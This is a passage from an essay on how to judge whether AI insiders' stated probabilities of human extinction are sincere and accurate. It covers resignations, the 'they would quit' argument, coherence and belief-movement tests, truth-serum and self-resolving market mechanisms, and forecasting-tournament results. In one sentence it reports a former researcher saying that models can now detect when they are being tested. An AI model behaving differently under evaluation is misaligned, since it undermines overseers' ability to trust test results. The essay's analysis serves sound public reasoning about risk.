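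Employees' interests may conflict with their employer's. Big Technology notes that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups. An employee who holds shares may therefore gain from stating a low probability if he stays and a high one if he leaves. The minister could roughly correct for a known bias, but here she can't tell whether to correct upwards or downwards.

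A speaker's interests and conduct can at most bring a listener closer to knowing what he believes. Big Technology accepts that many people in Silicon Valley earnestly fear that AI could harm humanity, but still dismisses their percentages as guesswork.

### What Kokotajlo and Coxon gave up

Talk is more convincing when the speaker gives something up. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

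He then refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. According to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024), signing was worth about $2 million to him in equity. The equity was vested, meaning he had already earned it, but OpenAI told departing employees in their exit papers that they had to sign to keep it.

He seems not to have lost the money. After the agreements became public in May 2024, NBC Los Angeles reported on a memo in which OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity, and would not, whether or not they had signed. But he decided before OpenAI promised this, so as evidence of what he believed, his decision should be judged by the loss he expected, about $2 million.

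Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports him saying that employees must stay six months before any equity vests, so he left with none. He told her he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Nobody has published the value of what he gave up. Alexander writes that it was likely millions, but he appears to be guessing.

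Coxon still has equity in OpenAI, where he used to work, so he could profit from his own warnings of extinction if such warnings do make AI companies look more valuable. But he also accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which would be an odd way to promote either.

Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their stock had vested. They gave up future pay but could keep what they had earned. Motives also differ among people whom the press groups together. A commentary NDTV published in the week Coxon resigned lists several earlier departures, including Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. People can object to military uses of AI whatever probability they assign to human extinction.

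Such a sacrifice is a costly signal only if it is easier for believers than for pretenders. Fear of extinction alone doesn't make it much easier unless the believer thinks extinction is very likely. To a person who sees a 10% chance that everyone will die before he can spend it, $2 million is worth about $1.8 million. At 80%, which Alexander gives as Kokotajlo's estimate, it would be worth $400,000. For most believers, conscience probably makes a larger difference. A believer may feel that he is helping to cause a disaster, or that he can help prevent one by speaking freely. Giving up the money would ease his conscience, but a pretender would get no such relief.

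The rewards for whistleblowers could make the sacrifice easier for insincere speakers too. Mills reports that Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within a day or so. But Coxon had to give up some shares before he knew that his post would become famous, and most resignation posts don't, which is a reason to doubt the cynical view that he exchanged the shares for fame.

Both men's conduct is good evidence that they were seriously worried, but much weaker evidence of how probable they thought catastrophe was. Someone with a strong conscience who put the probability at 5% might have done what Kokotajlo did, and so might someone who put it at 80%. In the post announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which isn't a probability. Hubinger did give a probability, but he hasn't given up his job. The public therefore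 has stronger evidence of sincerity for Coxon's vaguer statement than for Hubinger's probability.

Sacrifices are also poor evidence of accuracy. In 2011, some followers of the American preacher Harold Camping spent their savings on advertising that Judgment Day would fall on 21 May. They were clearly sincere, but their prediction was wrong. Coxon has better evidence than they had, because he spent three years training models at two leading companies. He told Mills, for example, that models can now detect when researchers are testing them. But he also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He fears that it will have to do so as the race continues, and a listener has to judge that forecast on its merits.

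### Calm in the press and afraid in private

In posts quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could "Kill All Humans"*, Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he hears the same people express fear privately. If he is right, critics who suspect the industry of exaggerating are wrong, and its public estimates are too low.

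Coxon gave up his equity, which makes it more credible that he is honestly reporting what he heard. But that can't show that the people he heard are typical. A worried employee may spend his time with worried colleagues and remember their frightened remarks better than their dull ones. Coxon's colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are, in general, more concerned, which fits Coxon's account. But Marks had similar colleagues and shared many of Coxon's concerns, so he is not a fully independent witness.

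People also have reasons to adjust what they say in private. At a company known for taking the danger seriously, a researcher may earn her colleagues' respect by talking gravely about extinction, and may seem naive if she shrugs it off. If she tells a journalist 5% and her team 20%, the 20% isn't necessarily her real estimate. She may be giving each audience the end of her range that suits it.

Former employees have sometimes had a contractual reason to sound calm. Those who signed OpenAI's exit papers promised never to disparage the company, and OpenAI didn't release most of them from that promise until May 2024. Before then, it would have been a mistake to take their silence as a sign that they weren't worried, but listeners couldn't easily have known that.

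Marks's post also included a letter from more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The letter is more evidence than one man's account of private conversations. But signing a letter with a thousand others requires little sacrifice, and someone who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably sign it.

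### "If they believed it, they would quit"

Most of the people who sign such letters keep their jobs, and critics often treat this as proof that they don't mean what they say. Applied to Hubinger, the argument goes something like this:

1. Anyone who gave AI more than a 10% chance of killing everyone would think that nobody should build it.
2. Anyone who thought that nobody should build it would conclude that working at Anthropic makes things worse.
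3. Anyone who thought their job made things worse would quit.
4. Hubinger hasn't quit.
5. Therefore, he doesn't really give AI more than a 10% chance of killing everyone.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and nobody disputes that Hubinger still works at Anthropic. The other premises are all doubtful.

A person might accept a 10% risk of extinction because he expects enormous benefits. The NDTV commentary mentions Amodei's hopes for a world without poverty or disease. Suppose a man expects to live another 40 years, and AI has a 10% chance of killing him immediately and a 90% chance of giving him five extra years. He can then expect 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 years with AI, slightly more than without it, so he could sincerely fear AI and still want it for himself. Many people would think it monstrous to take that gamble on behalf of eight billion others, and the commentary argues that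 the decision deserves a more democratic process. But this is an objection to his ethics, and he could be reckless and still believe the probability he states.

Someone who thinks nobody should build superintelligence might still work at a company that is trying to build it. NDTV reports the view that researchers can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and Hubinger's job is to work on making such AI safe. If he thought his team's work reduced the chance of extinction by one hundredth of a percentage point, he could expect it to save 800,000 lives. Assigning a high probability to catastrophe would then be a reason for him to stay in his job.

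This reply is less useful to people whose work makes models more capable, as Coxon's did. The Polish broadcaster RMF24 reports in *„Igrają z naszym życiem". Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* that he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety.

People who build something they fear usually argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway, so it had better be the most careful company. Coxon gives his own explanation in posts that the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ reproduces at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply absorbed the risks, while those at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build superintelligence first.

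Whether this is a good reason depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose that if Anthropic stayed out, a rival would build superintelligence with a 15% risk of extinction. If Anthropic joins the race, it has an even chance of winning with a system that carries an 8% risk, but the added pressure makes the rival careless and raises the rival's risk to 20%. The overall risk is then 14%, so joining helps a little. If the pressure raised the rival's risk to 25%, the overall risk would be 16.5%, and joining would make things worse. Two people at Anthropic who disagreed only about how much the pressure raises the rival's risk could therefore reach opposite decisions about whether to resign.

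Coxon thinks that entering the race requires extraordinary confidence that no better course is available. This is a strong criticism of the company's strategy. But an employee who is wrongly confident that there is no better course may still be sincere about the danger, since the mistake only makes sense for someone who takes the danger seriously.

The remaining premise is that people quit jobs they believe are harmful. Many do, but people also keep smoking after accepting that it may kill them. An employee may stay for the salary, to be with friends, or because he keeps putting off the decision. It would be fair to call him weak, but he may still believe the probability he states.

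### How much should leaving and staying count?

Staying in the job might still be evidence of insincerity, even though it isn't proof. Some invented numbers show how weak that evidence can be. Suppose that among employees who say they fear extinction, 5% of the sincere ones and 0.5% of the insincere ones would quit over it in a given year. Suppose also that a listener initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee is sincere.

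If the employee quits, the probability that he is sincere becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005) = 91%

If he stays, it becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.995) = 49%

Quitting is strong evidence of sincerity because sincere speakers are ten times as likely to quit as insincere ones. Nearly everyone stays, though, so staying is very weak evidence of insincerity. Critics are right that the fact that Hubinger still works at Anthropic counts against his sincerity, but on these numbers it should lower a listener's confidence that he is sincere by about one percentage point.

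Staying would be stronger evidence of insincerity if sincere people usually quit. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI left within several months. If 50% of sincere employees and 5% of insincere ones would quit, quitting would still raise the listener's confidence that the speaker is sincere to 91%, but staying would lower it to 34%.

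We can't use Kokotajlo's figure as the rate for sincere people, though. People leave jobs for many reasons, and OpenAI had disbanded its team on long-term risks in May of that year, which might have driven out both worried and unworried staff. If 50% of sincere people and 40% of insincere people would have left, then leaving would raise the probability that someone is sincere from 50% to only 56%.

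The total number of resignations can also be informative. At the original annual rates of 5% for sincere employees and 0.5% for the others, a company where 1,000 employees say they fear extinction would lose about 45 of them in a year if 900 were sincere, and nine or ten if only 100 were. RMF24 relays a Wall Street Journal report that Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic because of the risks of AI. A sceptic could reasonably say that if most staff were as frightened as Coxon claims, more would have left.

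This argument is better than the one about Hubinger alone, but it depends on the invented 5% yearly quit rate for sincere employees. Anthropic attracts people who think a careful company should be at the front of the race, and they may be unusually likely to stay however frightened they are. If only 0.5% of sincere employees would quit in a year, the same rate as insincere ones, the number of resignations would not help us estimate how many employees are sincere.

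Similar numbers apply to people who call the risk negligible. Suppose 99.5% of the executives who sincerely dismiss the danger would stay in the industry, as would 95% of those who publicly dismiss it but secretly worry about it. If a listener thinks an executive is 50% likely to be sincere, she should raise that to 51% when he stays. She would learn more if a safety researcher became convinced the danger was tiny and gave up a well-paid job and his colleagues' good opinion to say so.

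## Can a forecast be tested without its outcome?

A speaker's behavior can show that they are worried, but it rarely shows whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 5% or 80%. Listeners who care about the number can compare it with the speaker's other estimates, past and present, or with other people's estimates, without waiting for the outcome.

### Do the parts fit the headline?

Suppose a researcher gives advanced AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and says that if it does arrive, there is a 30% chance that it will cause human extinction by then. She has committed herself to a probability of at least

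0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

and more if weaker AI could also kill everyone. If she tells a newspaper that her p(doom) is 10%, her three numbers can't all match her credences.

Her listeners can't tell which number to distrust. She could make the numbers consistent by lowering the chance of advanced AI to 33%, or by lowering the risk it brings to 11%. They may not conflict at all if the 10% has a different time limit or condition. The mismatch is worth asking her about, but it is weak evidence that she is lying.

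De Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, meaning one that breaks the rules of probability, there is a coherent set with a lower total squared error whatever happens. Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance and survival an 80% chance. If humanity survives, the squared errors add up to 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. With forecasts of 15% and 85%, they would have added up to 0.045. If humanity dies out, the totals are 1.45 and 1.445. But the improvement is tiny, and 60% and 40% for extinction and survival would be just as coherent as 15% and 85%.

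Some evidence suggests that coherent forecasters are also more accurate. Guanchun Wang and colleagues, in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), studied nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Giving more weight to people whose answers were consistent with one another made the combined forecasts more accurate. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), asked people extra, related questions and used the answers to correct and weight their forecasts, which improved on a simple average by up to 30%. Part of the benefit probably comes from picking out people who are good with numbers or took the task seriously. They may forecast elections better without knowing anything special about AI.

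A careful liar can pass the check. Suppose he believes the chance of extinction is 3% but wants to say 40%. He can say that advanced AI has an 80% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of causing extinction. He only has to imagine someone who believes 40% and answer as that person would. A sincere speaker may do worse if she has never multiplied her numbers together.

### How much should a credence move?

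Changes in a speaker's number over time are harder to get right by arithmetic alone. A rational forecaster can't expect her next forecast to be higher, on average, than her present one. If she is sure she will say 30% next year, she already has whatever reasons will make her say it, so she should say 30% now.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this principle into a test. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecast, and uncertainty as p(1−p), where p is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is therefore largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. So people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to certainty.

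One of their examples uses two tosses of a fair coin. A woman begins with a credence of 25% that both will land heads, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time the first toss is tails, and her credence drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, equal to her initial uncertainty.

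The proof takes one line of algebra. If her forecast changes from p to q, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q−p)² − [p(1−p) − q(1−q)] = (2p−1)(p−q)

Since q equals p on average, the right-hand side averages zero.

A commentator's p(doom) might go from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10%. Each change adds 0.2² = 0.04 to his total movement, which comes to 0.16, while his uncertainty is 0.09 both at the start and at the end. This looks bad, because he has changed his mind four times without becoming any less uncertain.

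But the equation only holds on average, and a single path can depart far from it. In the coin example, half of all paths have more movement than the initial uncertainty, even though the woman makes no mistakes. A rational forecaster who starts at 10% has an expected movement of at most 0.09. Movement is never negative, so it could reach the commentator's 0.16 in as many as 56% of cases without pushing the average above that limit. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for a single path starting at 10%, their test rejects rationality at the usual 5% level only if movement exceeds 1.64, about ten times the commentator's. They say this cutoff is conservative.

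A listener can learn a little more from the exact pattern. At 10%, a rational forecaster has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 30%, since otherwise her expected credence would exceed 10%. From 30%, she has at most a seven in nine chance of falling back to 10%. She would therefore complete the commentator's zigzag at most (1/3 × 7/9)² ≈ 7% of the time. His zigzag is only weak evidence that he is irrational, because the listener didn't choose him at random. Thousands of people state a p(doom), and those whose numbers swing attract attention.

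The test is much more powerful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to nearly 600,000 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers had made about 291 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in the volunteers' uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, so the excess seems to be partly a personal trait. Random typing errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess. On a large sports betting exchange, by contrast, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal.

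People who follow AI may be especially prone to excess movement. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. People who follow AI see a lot of news about it, most of which is weak evidence about extinction.

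The test still can't catch someone whose forecast never changes. A sceptic who has said 0.01% for ten years shows no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so he passes even if he ignored every development in that time. The test also measures only whether the stated numbers change sensibly, so it can miss exaggeration. Suppose a campaigner always doubles his credence before stating it. If his credence is 10% and is equally likely to go to 5% or 15%, his stated probability is 20% and is equally likely to go to 10% or 30%. Those two possibilities average to 20%, as the test requires, so he passes despite exaggerating every time.

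### Paying forecasters to predict one another

The speaker has nothing at stake in tests of coherence or movement, so they give her no reason to think hard or be honest. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a payment that doesn't depend on the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets.

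This is meant to encourage her to estimate the truth. If she expects the other group to be careful and unbiased, her own best estimate is also her best guide to their answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes accuracy as the natural point for everyone to converge on if they all expect each other to aim for it.

They could also converge on a different answer. This game has several equilibria, which are sets of answers where nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them say zero, the third can win only by saying zero too.

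Giving the careful answer is the only equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will do the serious work, if the prize is worth the effort, and if everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. The last assumption is the hardest to accept for AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters and the AI experts still gave very different forecasts after months of work.

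Their mathematical model also assumes that forecasters have no opinion before they start their research. Without that assumption, honesty may not be the best strategy, even among careful people. Suppose everyone begins at 2%, and one forecaster's research convinces her that the risk is 10%. She expects the others to have found some of the same evidence but not all of it, so her best guess of their median lies somewhere between 2% and 10%. She does better by reporting that guess than by reporting 10%.

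The method did fairly well in an experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. In early June 2021 they forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. In one group, Karger and colleagues promised $100 to the five people whose forecasts turned out to be most accurate. In another, they promised it to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, they drew the winners by lottery.

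On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 under ordinary scoring, −0.52 under reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. The first two scores are statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each person's forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring (−0.51 against −0.61), and chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time.

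This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting experts' forecasts can motivate them as well as rewarding them for predicting events. The comparison may somewhat overstate how well reciprocal scoring works, because a prize for the top five can tempt people under ordinary scoring to gamble on extreme answers. More importantly, participants could look up recent case counts and oil prices, and knew that the superforecasters could too, but nobody can look up comparable data for extinction.

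A second study shows that forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 and how much 13 policies would reduce them. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in a similar order (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but the true figure was just under 379,000. They gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths in 2021, and the count had passed that number by the end of September.

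Karger and colleagues then asked the forecasters anonymously whether they had reported their true beliefs. Twelve of the 19 who answered said they always had. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their true beliefs by about 15% on average. Four forecasters said they did this because the other team might be biased, and three because it might have information their own team lacked. Seven had treated their own team's median as a good proxy for the other team's, even if it was wrong. More than a third of those who answered had therefore sometimes adjusted their numbers to fit the expected consensus, although they had been chosen for their commitment to accuracy.

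### Do good predictors of people fear AI less?

The tournament on existential risk also measured how well participants predicted one another's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. If skill at predicting others' forecasts is a sign of good judgment in general, this result favours the lower estimates.

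Someone who predicts other people's forecasts well might simply have typical opinions. People often use their own views as a guide to other people's, so someone near the middle of a group will find the group easier to predict. A participant who gave extinction 40% might understand AI very well and still misjudge how many superforecasters would say 0.1%. To separate skill from having typical opinions, researchers would need to compare people who hold the same view but differ in how well they predict others.

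Other measures of skill may support the opposite conclusion. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that Scott Alexander had singled out the forecasting group Samotsvety, Metaculus and possibly Peter Wildeford for strong results in his yearly forecasting contests. The reader added that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admitted that this was a very small sample, and that he might have noticed the pattern because he agreed with them.

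### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In reciprocal scoring, people predict other people's views, in the hope of producing an estimate of the truth. Drazen Prelec, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, and scores the two separately. This suits the question of sincerity because the respondent's own answer can be about their credence.

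Each respondent picks an answer and predicts what share of people will pick each one. Their score is

ln(actual share for your answer / average predicted share for it) + α × Σ [actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)]

The sum runs over all possible answers, the average is a geometric mean, and α is a positive weight that the organiser chooses. The first term rewards people whose answer is more common than the group predicted. The second term is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

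In an invented example, an organiser asks many experts whether their credence in extinction by 2100 is at least 10%. Before considering their own opinions, they all think it equally likely that half of experts would say yes or that only a tenth would. An expert who would say yes treats her own opinion as evidence that it is common, so she raises her probability that half would say yes to 5/6 and predicts that 43% will. An expert who would say no predicts 24%.

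Suppose that half of them really do say yes. The average prediction for yes is then 32.4%, so each person who said yes earns

ln(0.5 / 0.324) = 0.43

from the first term, while each person who said no loses 0.27. If only a tenth had said yes, they would each have lost 0.95, and those who said no would have gained 0.20. The expert who believes yes therefore expects 5/6 × 0.43 − 1/6 × 0.95 = 0.20 from answering honestly. She expects to lose 0.19 if she says no. The same calculation favours honesty for the people who believe no.

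Honesty is an equilibrium here because the group is large, everyone starts from the same view of how opinions might be distributed, and people with different opinions draw different conclusions about how common each opinion is. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to say no and predict that everyone will. They all score zero, though with α below 1 their average score would be higher if they were all honest. In another equilibrium, everyone gives the opposite of their real answer and predicts accordingly. They earn exactly what they would for honesty, but the organiser takes each answer for its opposite.

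The incentive to answer honestly vanishes if everyone knows how the group will answer. Suppose everyone has seen the latest AI Impacts survey and correctly expects the same result next time. The predicted and actual shares are then equal, so the first term is ln(1) = 0 for either answer, and lying doesn't lower anyone's score. The method works best where opinions are private, but surveys and interviews have made opinions about AI risk fairly public.

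Karger and colleagues cite large online experiments from 2017 in which Prelec's method made people more honest. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the experiments on this whole family of methods as limited and their results as mixed.

### Peer prediction and self-resolving markets

Respondents may find it tedious to predict a whole distribution of answers. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser propose a method called peer prediction, in which the organiser makes the prediction for them. When an expert in the example above says yes, the organiser enters a forecast of 43% that another expert, picked at random, will say yes. When an expert says no, she enters 24%. She then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the other expert's answer. An expert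 who believes yes thinks the chance is 43%, so he wants her to enter that number, which she will do if he answers honestly.

For this to work, the organiser must know the experts' shared starting view, and each expert must expect the others to be honest. But the experts can do better by colluding. Under the quadratic rule, honest experts lose about 0.20 on average. If they all say no regardless of their opinion, the organiser still enters 24% each time, and each expert loses only 0.24² ≈ 0.06 because nobody says yes.

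Srinivasan and colleagues tried to remove this temptation with a market that settles itself. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and report their own probability. After each report, the market ends with some fixed chance. The organiser treats the last forecast as if it were the truth, and pays the earlier forecasters for how much they improved on the person before them. If the last forecast is r, yours is q and the one before yours was q₀, you receive

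r ln(q/q₀) + (1−r) ln((1−q)/(1−q₀))

Raising the forecast from 10% to 20% earns you 0.044 if the market ends at 20% and loses you 0.037 if it ends at 10%. If everyone repeats the starting number, they all earn nothing because nobody improves on anyone else's forecast, which makes this equilibrium much less attractive than it is in peer prediction. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too few people follow them to judge their work.

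An honest forecaster expects the final forecast to equal her own, on average, for the same reason that she can't expect her own credence to rise. She might still gain by exaggerating, because the last forecaster will see her report and the formula scores confident agreement higher than hesitant agreement. But her influence on the final forecast shrinks as more people with independent evidence forecast after her.

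The number of forecasters who must come after her depends on how good their evidence is. Suppose each person's private evidence points the right way 70% of the time. By the formula that Srinivasan and colleagues derive, 45 later forecasters are enough to bring her credence within one percentage point of the final forecast she expects. Bringing it within a tenth of a point takes 71. An error of one point might be acceptable for an ordinary political question, but it is more than twice the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast for extinction by 2100.

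The proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that all forecasters are rational and risk-neutral and start from the same view. It also assumes that their evidence is never too weak and is independent once the truth is fixed. Dozens of people could hardly have independent evidence about AI extinction when they have read the same few books and papers. The shared starting view is also doubtful. Srinivasan and colleagues build on a theorem by Robert Aumann, and on later work showing that rational people who start from the same view and keep exchanging estimates must eventually agree. The tournament's participants never came close to agreeing, so at least one of these assumptions failed for them.

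*Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), which considers using these markets for a different purpose, raises further worries. The markets require traders who don't care about the outcome and whose predictions don't affect it. Campaigners and AI executives do care, and they state their probabilities partly in the hope of affecting the outcome. Whoever trades last also has a lot of power, because everyone else is paid according to that person's prediction.

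There is little evidence on how self-resolving markets would work in practice. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. This success may not carry over to self-resolving markets, because the traders had thought they were betting on the replications. People who know that only the final price matters might trade as they would in a bubble, buying at 40% because they expect the next person to pay 50%.

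*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) is more optimistic. It proposes a play-money market in which a random draw picks the winning side, so a final price of 30% gives the "yes" side a 30% chance of winning. It argues that traders can settle into sharing what they know in a chat and trading as if the truth would decide the winner. The argument relies partly on data from a conventional market, through reasoning that is not fully formalised. That is weaker support than an experiment in which traders knew from the start that nobody would ever check the answer.

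### What happens to a well-founded minority view?

Critics can object that most of these methods pay people to agree with the consensus they expect, whether or not it is right. Under reciprocal scoring, the objection is plainly correct for some people. Suppose a researcher has strong reasons to put the probability of extinction at 20%, but expects the other group's median to be 2%. She earns the most by writing 2%. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster also cares about the truth for its own sake. If she cares about the truth and the prize equally, she writes 11%, halfway between her own estimate and the median she expects. A sceptic who believes 0.01% but is scored against a panel of worried researchers has the same incentive to raise his number.

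Karger and colleagues reply that a large group will probably find whatever she has found. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering her evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But if the evidence is so obscure that each person has only a 1% chance, the chance that they all miss it is 61%. The team also has to find the evidence convincing. An AI researcher may have an argument that the other group has read many times and rejected.

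They also reply that forecasters with strong records are unusually well calibrated, so nobody should expect them to be biased. This is reasonable for elections and epidemics, where the records come from. But it assumes the point in dispute when applied to extinction, because people who hold a minority view about AI usually think that good forecasters of ordinary events are wrong about extinction.

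Prelec's method treats minorities better. In the example with the experts, people who say yes can be in the minority and still win, as long as there are more of them than the group predicted. If 30% say yes and the average prediction is 20%, each of them gains ln(1.5) = 0.41. A worried researcher therefore has a good reason to say she is worried if she suspects that many colleagues secretly agree with her, but not if she knows she is almost alone, however good her evidence is.

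An organiser can protect her by asking separately for her own credence and her prediction of the group's, and paying only for the prediction. She can then write 20% for herself and 2% for the group without losing money, but she again has no financial incentive to report her own credence honestly.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) suggests paying for evidence as well as beliefs. Traders can submit evidence that helps decide between the possible answers, and the market settles according to the evidence the crowd collected rather than its final opinion. A lone researcher with a new experimental result could profit from publishing it even if everyone had expected her to be wrong. The market would help her less if she and her critics had already seen the same experiments and disagreed about what they imply for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

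## What can a speaker publish so that the number can be checked sooner?

Someone who gives a probability of extinction by 2100 can also publish forecasts for the next few years, which listeners can soon compare with what happened. But a good record on those forecasts supports her number for 2100 only if people who forecast the near future well also tend to be right about extinction.

### Do good short-range forecasters agree about extinction?

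The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a way to look for a connection, because in 2022 the same people answered questions about both the next few years and the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Four of these concerned tests of AI, and AI did better than either group expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

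| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities in each column favours the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the four results were independent. All four depended on AI models improving faster than people expected, so a forecaster who missed one was likely to miss the others. If the four were effectively a single surprise, averaging the probabilities in each column favours the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

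The experts had no such lead across the whole set of questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast had been $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Overall, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

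The institute also divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on these questions and compared each quarter's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-range estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The scores therefore do little to help a listener choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction and the AI experts' 3%.

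This doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless over long periods, because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Luck can hide a real correlation in such data. If only a tenth of the variation in scores came from skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and estimates of risk would show up as about 0.13, below the roughly 0.15 needed for significance even with all 169 participants.

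A strong correlation would also have been hard to interpret. It would have shown that people who forecast well over three years lean towards one view of extinction, but they could all be making the same mistake about a subject nobody has practised forecasting.

More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, that will be evidence for the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, the evidence for the superforecasters' forecast will be weak, a factor of less than 1.1.

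### Questions that would change someone's mind

A crux is a shorter-term question whose answer would change someone's long-range probability by a stated amount. It would be more useful than a question about the price of hydrogen, which was never likely to reveal much about extinction. Karger and colleagues warned in 2022 that short-range proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a procedure for finding cruxes.

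The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The participant then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They also gave the probability of extinction if the event happened. Participants repeated this for later dates, usually producing a series of increasingly worrying events. These events become the questions in a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each possible answer and shows a revised probability of extinction at the end of each path. The researchers promised $1,000 to participants whose questions turned out to be among the most valuable.

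Participants described their events loosely, so a team of writers turned them into 75 questions that a future judge could settle. Eight superforecasters answered all of them, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, along with guesses from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list. They then asked the superforecasters and 11 experts for more careful forecasts.

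To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how far each answer would move a person's probability. If p is the present probability of extinction and q is the probability after an answer, the distance between them is

q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

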